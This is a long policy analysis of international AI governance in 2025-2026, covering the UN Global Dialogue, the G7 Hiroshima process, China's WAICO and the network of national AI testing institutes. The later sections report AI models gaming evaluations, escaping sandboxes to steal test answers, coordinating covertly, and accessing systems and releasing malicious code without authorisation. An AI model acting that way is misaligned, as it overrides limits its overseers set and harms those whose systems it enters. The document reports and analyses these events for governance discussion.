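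Companies and campaigners put other concerns first. The business groups' *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published by AFICTA, opened with "inclusive adoption" and called for policies that would help close gaps in infrastructure and skills. Five civil-society coalitions, in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, welcomed the attention to risks and inequalities and stressed the unequal distribution of power over AI. Both groups wanted access for more people, which business presented largely as a problem of investment and the coalitions as one of power.

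The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise for development weighed against its risks; the need to close divides in computing power and skills; the protection of human rights, especially children's; and the need for international cooperation. None of them concerns severe risks such as misuse or loss of control. This suggests that the warnings from Guterres and Bengio had less effect on the co-chairs' conclusions than the calls for capacity. It does not prove that delegations disagreed about these risks, because the co-chairs wrote the summary themselves and governments did not negotiate it.

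### Attendance and the figure of 111

Delegations from 163 countries took part, along with more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. About 30 member states sent no delegation, although Guterres spoke of 193 nations stepping through the door together. The Dialogue still had by far the widest participation of any official meeting on AI governance to date.

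allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that Guterres said in November that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Taken literally, this can't be right, because it would leave only 52 countries in Geneva with any earlier experience. Five months before the Geneva meeting, 89 countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Even if every member state absent from Geneva was one of those 89, more than 52 of the endorsers must have been there. Guterres's figure probably counts countries that belonged to none of a particular set of AI initiatives, like the 119 in the Paris organisers' press kit.

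The point behind the figure is sound. Endorsing a finished declaration gives a country much less influence than helping to set the agenda, which few governments had been able to do at the summits.

### American opposition and Chinese support

The United States has moved from leading UN work on AI to opposing it. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* (2025) contrasts current US policy with the March 2024 resolution and with the first Trump administration's support for international AI principles in 2019. The change was gradual, and American diplomats still let the General Assembly adopt the August 2025 resolution by consensus, seven months after Trump returned to office.

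In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", Newsday reported.

Days later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI. He argued that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. In September, he also warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

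The charge of overreach fits the Panel poorly, because its reports must be "non-prescriptive", it cannot regulate anyone, and the United States had twice accepted its creation by consensus. The worry about drift is better supported. During the 2025 talks, the planned outcome grew from a co-chairs' summary to an Assembly resolution before governments reduced it again. A state that wants no international rules on AI has some reason to object early, but if it stays outside, it loses influence over what the others write.

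China presented itself in Geneva as a supporter of the UN. In the session on AI divides, its ambassador, Jia Guide, called for the UN to remain the "main channel" for AI governance, with capacity building as the focus. He added that digital sovereignty gives countries the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

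American officials also appeal to sovereignty, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents rejecting global governance as the way to achieve it. China and the United States both want other countries to use their technology, and neither asked the UN to limit what its own companies can build. China's support for the UN is therefore weak evidence that it would accept strict UN rules on frontier models. An agenda centred on capacity building brings China allies among developing countries without restricting Chinese AI developers.

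### Legitimacy, and a list without an order

The UN's best argument is that everyone will bear the risks of AI while only a few countries control its development. Chetty, who directs Research ICT Africa, observes in *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* that ideas of AI risk differ across continents, and argues that international red lines must also cover dangers in the Global South. Chetty also asks how people would keep control of superintelligence, and developing countries can raise both concerns.

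Agreement by all members can also make a decision last. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and Chatham House points out that his successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it. Funding is less certain. In the resolution, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions, including from companies. These contributions must be made public, but donors could still influence the work.

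Critics are right that agreement among all member states tends to produce a list of subjects. The General Assembly added subjects far more easily than it ranked them, and even a long list leaves out something that someone wants included. In one United Nations transcript, a senior official of the UN Environment Programme calls the agenda of a meeting on AI "quite a packed agenda already" and then notes that the environment is missing. The environment does not appear in the resolution's seven subjects either.

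Nobody had to agree a text in Geneva, so the consensus rule does not fully explain the lack of priorities there. The co-chairs could have chosen a few topics but preferred to include nearly everything. They may have judged that a first meeting needed goodwill more than results, and with the United States hostile to the whole exercise, this was a reasonable choice. But it meant that the Dialogue missed an opportunity to ask governments for something specific on frontier systems.

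Chatham House describes a way round the problem, called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which came out of the summit. The UN would connect existing initiatives, and smaller coalitions would go ahead with tasks such as detecting deepfakes or sharing computing power. Costa Rica suggested starting with "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable classifications of risk and compatible systems for reporting incidents. These would also help with severe risks, since a government can hardly warn others about a dangerous model if they define an incident differently. But Chatham House accepts that the arrangement could not bind the United States or China, and it could add to the fragmentation it is meant to reduce.

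The members have put off choosing priorities until the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair it. They must consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens that September. The same review may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms, so any state that dislikes the proposed priorities can also bargain over the future of the two bodies.

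## The G7 and China's World AI Cooperation Organization: two groups with different agendas

A government that finds the UN too slow or too broad can agree on a text with a few partners and then invite other countries to join. The G7 did this in 2023 with a code of conduct for AI developers. China is doing something similar with a new body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China is not a member of the G7, and the United States has not signed the WAICO agreement.

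### The Hiroshima process and its code for developers

In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss the governance of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Economic Diplomacy*, the main results were guiding principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The G7 published the code on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

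The British government had said it was leaving bias and misinformation to other bodies, including the Hiroshima process. But the code also covers severe risks, and in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration. The first of its 11 actions is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Its examples of risks include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Bias, disinformation and loss of privacy are on the same list. The G7 also asked developers to protect their models from theft, report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and give priority to uses such as health, education and the climate.

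So the G7 had a broad agenda from the start but was still specific about catastrophe. This was easier because the code placed almost no obligations on the governments that wrote it. Its actions were voluntary and meant for companies.

For over a year, outsiders had no standard way to see what companies were doing about the code. The G7 finished a reporting framework in December 2024, under Italy's presidency, and the OECD launched it on its website in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about matters such as risk evaluation, security and the labelling of AI content, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *News & Updates* therefore overstates the framework's role when it describes it as a mechanism for checking compliance by organisations that commit to the code voluntarily. About 20 organisations took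 part in the first round.

The scheme is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that it does not require a company to say when it would stop developing a model. But every company answers the same questions, so readers can compare their answers. The two schemes also overlap. Anthropic, for example, uses the OECD reports to describe how it carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it also needed for the Seoul commitments.

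### From governance to adoption

By the time Canada hosted the G7 at Kananaskis in June 2025, leaders were more interested in getting people to use AI. Their statement on AI was about prosperity and dealt mostly with adoption by small firms and public services. *G7 France*, a publication prepared for the following year's summit, describes the aims of the digital measures agreed in Canada as growth, resilience and competitiveness, with "attention to global inclusion and security".

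Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, calculates that 47% of the commitments leaders made at Kananaskis were on digital subjects. This is partly because Canada replaced the usual long communiqué with short statements on single subjects, including one on AI and one on quantum technology. A count of digital commitments also includes both a promise to help small firms buy software and a promise to test a dangerous model.

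In May 2024, Japan led the creation of a Friends Group for governments that support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima process. By March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions, along with 38 partner organisations, mostly companies and international bodies. Most of these governments had no part in writing the code, so they could only accept its scope or decline to join.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divided its action plan between governance and the "social deployment" of AI. The governance part includes workshops on the OECD reports, seminars on transparency, and a study, co-led by a South Korean school, of how well different frameworks fit together. For deployment, the World Bank and Japan planned courses on skills, infrastructure and AI for local languages. Little of the plan concerns severe risks. SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' safety frameworks, offered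 a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, and Singapore proposed a session on the risks of AI agents.

### Evian, June 2026: access becomes a G7 problem

Three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, citing national security. According to Bitter, the company shut them down worldwide without advance notice. Allied governments learned that a decision in Washington could cut off their own companies and ministries within hours.

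Although AI was not the main subject of the Evian summit, the leaders gave it a working session on the last day, 17 June. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did executives from leading AI companies in every other G7 country and one from India. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, writes that G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session only once before, at Deauville in 2011. Governments had invited companies to the Bletchley and Seoul summits partly to obtain promises about safety. At Evian, the leaders also wanted to know who would be able to use the models.

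*G7 France* had expected the summit to focus on improving AI safety and building strong international governance. The leaders did agree to some work on risk. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that they planned to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Bitter adds that they agreed to share data and "impartial evaluations" of AI models, to assess models by common standards, and to rely on an existing group of cyber experts to exchange information on frontier models "as appropriate". None of the commitments Bitter quotes concerns loss of control.

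The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries other than the United States access to advanced American models. They did not settle its terms at the summit, but Emmanuel Macron, the host, expected progress within weeks.

France, Germany and Japan, all rich countries, also raised access at Evian, which weakens the argument that it is a developing-country concern that distracts from safety. Access and safety were also hard to separate in this case, because the American order was itself a security measure. If governments agree that someone should be able to switch off a dangerous model, the countries that depend on it will want to know who decides and what warning they will get.

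### China's initiative of 2023 and action plan of 2025

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. In the opening passage, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, the government said AI brings both huge opportunities and unpredictable risks. It then asked countries to give equal weight to development and security. The Chinese text uses the broad word *anquan* for security.

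The initiative is fairly direct about severe risks. China asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, proposed testing systems according to their risk, and wanted governments to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing the technology. It also opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs and objected to exclusive groups and "technological monopolies" that hold back other countries' AI.

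The principle of pairing development with security connects the items on this list. A government that accepts both aims can support safety tests and still condemn American controls on chip exports, because the controls harm development. China can also object to any proposed limit on its own developers by arguing that it puts too much weight on security. The principle offers no way to decide how much development would justify a given risk.

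In practice, development has received more space than safety. Only one of the 13 points in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in Shanghai in July 2025, is mainly about safety. In it, the government called for risk assessment and testing, shared information about threats, and emergency response. Most of the others concern infrastructure, data, industry, energy, open innovation and capacity building. Opening the Shanghai conference the same day, Premier Li Qiang made three suggestions, which WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* summarises as wider access, cooperation on innovation and joint governance. He also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported.

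### A signed agreement and an organisation still being set up

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened. By early August there were 37 signatories, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China. SESEC counts 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran, but not India or any G7 country.

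The World AI Cooperation Organization was not yet operating, although Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presented it as already in existence. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as calling ratification a step in preparing the organisation, which China still hoped to bring into operation.

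The agreement provides for a Council of members to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. WAICO would therefore have a permanent staff, unlike the AI summits. The Council may admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives the purpose as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

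The organisation has three priorities. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and to encourage open-source development. The third is to support the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact. Safety is part of the organisation's general purpose but not one of its priorities.

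Chinese officials also assured countries considering joining that membership would not affect their cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that members consider necessary, but an organisation that recruits members this way is unlikely to ask them to restrict a model soon.

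China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi used the conference to promise developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. That is only 1,000 places a year across all those countries, but the pledge specifies a number and a time period, unlike the outputs of the New Delhi summit.

China's claim to be supporting the UN is questionable, since WAICO is legally independent of it. António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". This is clearly a criticism of arrangements like the G7's, but WAICO could develop the same problem. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation or just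 adopt standards led by China.

### The texts compared

| Subject | G7 and Hiroshima process | China's initiative, action plan and WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | The code names weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models; Evian added work on cybersecurity and financial stability | The initiative calls for human control and action against misuse; WAICO has a general aim of safe AI |
| Access to technology | Training for Friends Group countries; discussion of access to American models for "trusted partners" | WAICO's first priority, with training, technology matching and open-source projects |
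| National sovereignty | Each country may apply the code in its own way; members want to depend less on the United States | A founding principle, with a promise of no unnecessary constraints |
| Role of companies | Developers follow the code and report through the OECD; executives meet leaders | The initiative gives developers duties; states run WAICO, which will help match suppliers with users |

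The two groups differ more in membership than in language. The Hiroshima process promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and SESEC's summary of WAICO's aims has the same three adjectives plus "ethical". Both groups also promise to train people in developing countries, and both let governments decide their own rules.

The two groups differ most in how they deal with companies. The G7's main text on AI addresses developers directly, and anyone can look up what a particular firm has reported. WAICO is for states, and its priorities do not include a scheme for companies to report on safety. China has domestic rules for its developers, but foreign governments cannot use WAICO to find out whether a Chinese laboratory has tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

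### Countries that joined both

PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes two paths for AI governance, one led by China through WAICO and the other by the United States through export controls. Many governments have declined to choose between them. Brunei, Cambodia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia and Viet Nam all signed the WAICO agreement, and the Japanese communications ministry's *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* lists all seven as members of the Friends Group as of May 2025.

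Viet Nam joined the Friends Group in December 2024 and signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026, along with Brunei, Iran, Sudan and Togo. It gave up nothing by signing, because the Friends Group is voluntary and Chinese officials had said that WAICO members could work with anyone. A Vietnamese official may be able to take a course in Japan one year and one in China the next. Similarly, Kenya is a founding member of WAICO and helped found the public-interest AI platform in Paris.

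In international relations, forum shopping means taking a subject to whichever body is most likely to handle it the way one wants. In the 1980s, for example, the United States and other rich countries moved patent and copyright rules from the UN's intellectual property agency into trade talks, where they could offer developing countries better access to their markets in return. Viet Nam's choice is milder, since neither group has imposed an obligation that it could use the other to escape.

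The case for separate groups is that partners who already agree on most things can write a text quickly and let others join later. The G7 finished its code in about five months, and China went from a proposal to a signed agreement in under a year. UN members took 11 months just to settle the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue. The G7's small membership may also have made it easier to name dangers such as models that copy themselves. But ministers from 27 countries agreed to similar language in Seoul seven months later, so a small group was useful for going first but not essential.

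The argument against having two separate groups is that the strongest states can each avoid the subject they like least. The United States can discuss frontier models at the G7 without China raising export controls, and China can discuss access in WAICO without the United States asking how Chinese laboratories test their models. This does little harm when the subject is training courses or company reports, and countries like Viet Nam may even benefit from the competition. It matters more for loss of control, because a precaution that only half of the leading developers take may protect nobody. The two governments would have to discuss that risk elsewhere, such as at the UN, at a summit or when Trump and Xi meet.

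The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which imposed no duties, so a meeting that includes both countries does not guarantee binding rules. The split between the G7 and WAICO makes a joint rule on dangerous models harder to negotiate, but neither country had shown much willingness to accept one before the split.

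## The network of national AI institutes: agreement on measurement

Ten government bodies that test AI have mostly avoided the argument over scope. They work together on how to measure what a model can do, and leave their governments to decide which results are worrying. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

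### From Seoul to San Francisco

TIME recounts that the British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit because they wanted the technical ability to evaluate the newest models themselves. Other countries followed, and at Seoul, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced a network of institutes to act on the leaders' statement of intent on AI safety science.

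Germany and Italy had signed the statement and were potential members, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* reports that in September 2024 the US government named Kenya as the last initial member. The others are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In their mission statement, they described themselves as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) lists three subjects at the meeting: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), and risk assessment for advanced systems. More than $11 million went to research on the risks of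 AI-generated content, which are mainly fakes and fraud rather than catastrophe.

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo advised the network's members to work towards consensus on some safety practices, particularly companies' safety frameworks. That would have involved the institutes in deciding how much risk is too much, a question ministers had left unsettled after Seoul. The network's first published guidance instead covers a much less contentious subject.

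### Three institutions drop the word "safety"

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

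This brought the institute closer to the Bletchley agenda. It kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For people worried about severe risks, the British change was therefore smaller than one might expect from the new name.

The American change is harder to judge. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick said he made the change because officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards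 and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI had stayed within NIST and become companies' main government contact for testing.

Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy non-profit, was more hopeful. It took CAISI's focus on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities as a sign that the administration understood that innovation and security belong together.

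The list of risks supports the non-profit's view, since weapons and cyberattacks were also the main examples of misuse at Bletchley, but the word "demonstrable" supports Carvao's. In 2025 loss of control was mostly a worry about what later systems might do, so officials with this mandate had a reason to put it last. They would find that harder to defend now, after reports in 2026 of AI systems eluding their makers' control.

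The centre changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* keeps the main sentence of the 2025 mandate almost unchanged, but replaces "commercial AI systems" with "commercial SI systems".

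The centre's circumstances changed far more than its mandate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff now report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it prominence and perhaps money.

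CAISSI, the American centre, has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance on how to test models. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI helps a person carry out a task.

The network dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but neither explains why the network removed that word. A likelier explanation is that the United States, which hosted the meeting, had removed the word from its own institute's name six months earlier, though no member has given this as the reason. Canada and Singapore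 still call their institutes AI safety institutes.

Britain became the network's coordinator and said that its mission was to build trust in AI and unlock its benefits. The United States, by contrast, said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it took part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The two governments could work on the same tests without settling this difference. The network's work changed less than its name, because members had been testing models together and arguing about method from the beginning.

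### A safety test in ten languages

American, British and Singaporean staff ran the first joint test as a pilot before the San Francisco meeting. They all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to answer from a given text.

The next exercise was larger and closer to what is usually meant by safety. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes it as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and every other member except the United States took part.

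The teams tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). Another AI model graded the answers, and human speakers of each language checked the grades.

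The participants found that the strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm. The AI grader and the human reviewers also agreed more closely in some languages than in others. Literal translation caused problems too, because a request that is plainly criminal in one country may make little sense in another, and a model's failure to understand a request is not really a refusal. The participants concluded that future tests needed translations adapted to each culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

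People on both sides of the argument about scope can use these findings without agreeing on which problem matters more. A Kenyan official can use them to ask for products that work properly in Kiswahili, and a British official can use them to ask whether a criminal could get past a safeguard by switching languages.

In a third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in the difficulties of running such tests than in the models' scores.

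### What has to match before scores can be compared

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Among other things, evaluators should state their objective in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Hardly any government would object to these points, but they are too general to ensure that two laboratories get the same score.

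In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the details in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators who use automatically graded tests. Among other topics, the guide covers how many attempts a model gets at each question. Suppose two institutes test the same model, which has a 30% chance of solving any question on each independent attempt. The first institute allows one attempt and reports a score of about 30%. The second allows five and counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, so its expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A minister who saw only the two percentages could think that the second institute had tested a far more dangerous model.

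The members identified several other choices that can make scores differ.

| Choice | What can go wrong if institutes choose differently |
|---|---|
| Definition of the ability | Two tests of "cyber skill" may measure different things |
| Scoring rules and graders | The same answer may pass in one country and fail in another |
| Prompts and reasoning effort | A capable model may score badly because the instructions suit it poorly |
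| Safeguards on or off | One score shows what the model can do, the other what it will do for an ordinary user |
| Company running the model | Some providers run a model in a weaker form than others |
| Questions used for practice | Scores may be too high if evaluators refine their prompts on the questions they report |

The members want scoring to be the same in every comparison, but they allow prompts to vary. If the purpose is to find the most a model can do, identical prompts may be unfair to a model that needs different instructions. To keep varied prompts from inflating the results, the members recommend refining the prompts on most of the questions, typically 70 to 80%, and keeping the rest unseen until the final run.

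Two of the errors the institutes warn about would be familiar to people who fear losing control of AI. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by finding the answers online or disabling a test they are failing. They may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that they are being tested. The institutes could respond by reading the transcripts and qualifying the score, without settling whether such behaviour is an early sign of catastrophe, which delegations at a summit could argue about for years.

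### Continuing to work, without deciding what counts as dangerous

The network's best achievement is surviving with all its members. It began in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration then opposed much of the other international work on AI. But the Trump administration also hosted the San Diego meeting, and it joined the other members in publishing the eight points days before it rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit.

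American officials had little reason to leave the network, since the guidance requires nothing of governments or companies and builds on a NIST document. NIST has said that the preliminary consensus reflects much of CAISI's work. As at the summits, the country that brings a draft has an advantage, though in the network the other members can check whether a method works.

This cooperation is limited because the guidance does not cover the interpretation of results. Suppose the British and Japanese institutes each find that a new model completes 40% of a difficult hacking exercise. The guidance can help them make sure that the two figures are comparable, but it cannot help them decide whether 40% should delay a release or whether they should warn the other members.

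The guidance also leaves out most of the tests that bear directly on severe risks. It excludes studies of whether a model helps people with a dangerous task, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and attempts to break safeguards, so it does not cover the network's own exercise in ten languages. The excluded tests are difficult, and starting with simpler ones was sensible. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will next pay particular attention to agents.

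A harder disagreement concerns risk models, which are explanations of how the thing a test measures could lead to real-world harm. Whether evaluations should use them is one of five open questions the members listed. To write a risk model, an evaluator has to name the harm, which reopens the old argument about scope. In July, members published papers on three of the five questions, but not on this one. In one of the papers, the French institute sensibly advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, though someone else has to make that decision.

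It would be unfair to blame the institutes for that. Scientists at a testing body have no mandate to tell an elected government how much danger to accept, and a threshold is of little use if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. But ministers have not done their part since Seoul. They can point to the network as evidence of international cooperation on safety while it works on questions that require no concessions from them. In November 2026 the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) recognised that the network could help make results comparable across regions, which is also a measurement task.

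The absence of China and India limits even the network's agreement on measurement, and the network has not added a member since its launch. The institutes can download openly released Chinese models and test them without anyone's permission, so they can learn some of what Chinese developers can do, but they cannot do this with models that companies keep private. Chinese officials also have little reason to trust the results while the American member describes its purpose as countering authoritarian influence.

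## Autumn 2026: loss of control returns in declarations by smaller groups

By the end of July 2026, it was harder to argue, as New Delhi summit co-organiser Abhishek Singh had in February, that the worst had not come true. Between 9 and 13 July, models that OpenAI was testing got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, describes the break-in in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He also reports that several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were also supposed to be offline, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code using false identities.

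More details came out in September. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel on AI described how OpenAI's agents had worked as a swarm and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

The incidents clearly support Barrot's conclusion that models can act outside the limits their designers intended, but they are weaker evidence that people could not regain control. The OpenAI models were trying to get the answers to a test, and the break-in lasted five days. But Barrot thinks it would be naive to assume governments have heard about every incident.

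The companies were issuing warnings too. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in September, and that a senior safety researcher there put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development. The slowdowns are better evidence than the warnings that executives were worried, because slowing down costs a company money, while warnings can be good publicity by implying that its product is powerful.

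When world leaders met at the UN General Assembly the same month, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality. But not all 128 speakers were worried about catastrophe, and the UN's report on the debate listed equitable access among the main concerns, alongside control and accountability.

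### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. It cites AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards that summer and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, whereas governments at Bletchley had written mostly about models that did not exist yet.

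They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators to assess the risks. A company can't make anything mandatory for its competitors, so this is in effect a request for legislation, which companies can't pass. Most of the signatories govern countries without a leading frontier developer, which may explain why they appealed to companies.

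They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.

The leaders made their most ambitious request to UN members, asking them to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue have none of these powers. But governments still have no agreed thresholds, so a new institution could not yet convene states on that basis.

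The Call has a narrow agenda and does not mention jobs, bias or the environment. It does address access, since the signatories wanted to reduce risks "without widening the gap between countries" in the benefits of AI. Specifically, it offers poorer countries help to judge whether frontier models are safe. In New Delhi, governments talked instead about sharing computing power and successful uses of AI, and a country that imports all its AI has good reason to want both kinds of help.

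Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the Future of Life Institute's figure of 22 countries is slightly too high. The Call remained open to other leaders.

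The United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were not among the first signatories. Kenya and South Africa signed this text about control at the outset, although both had also signed the agreement on China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which centres on capacity building.

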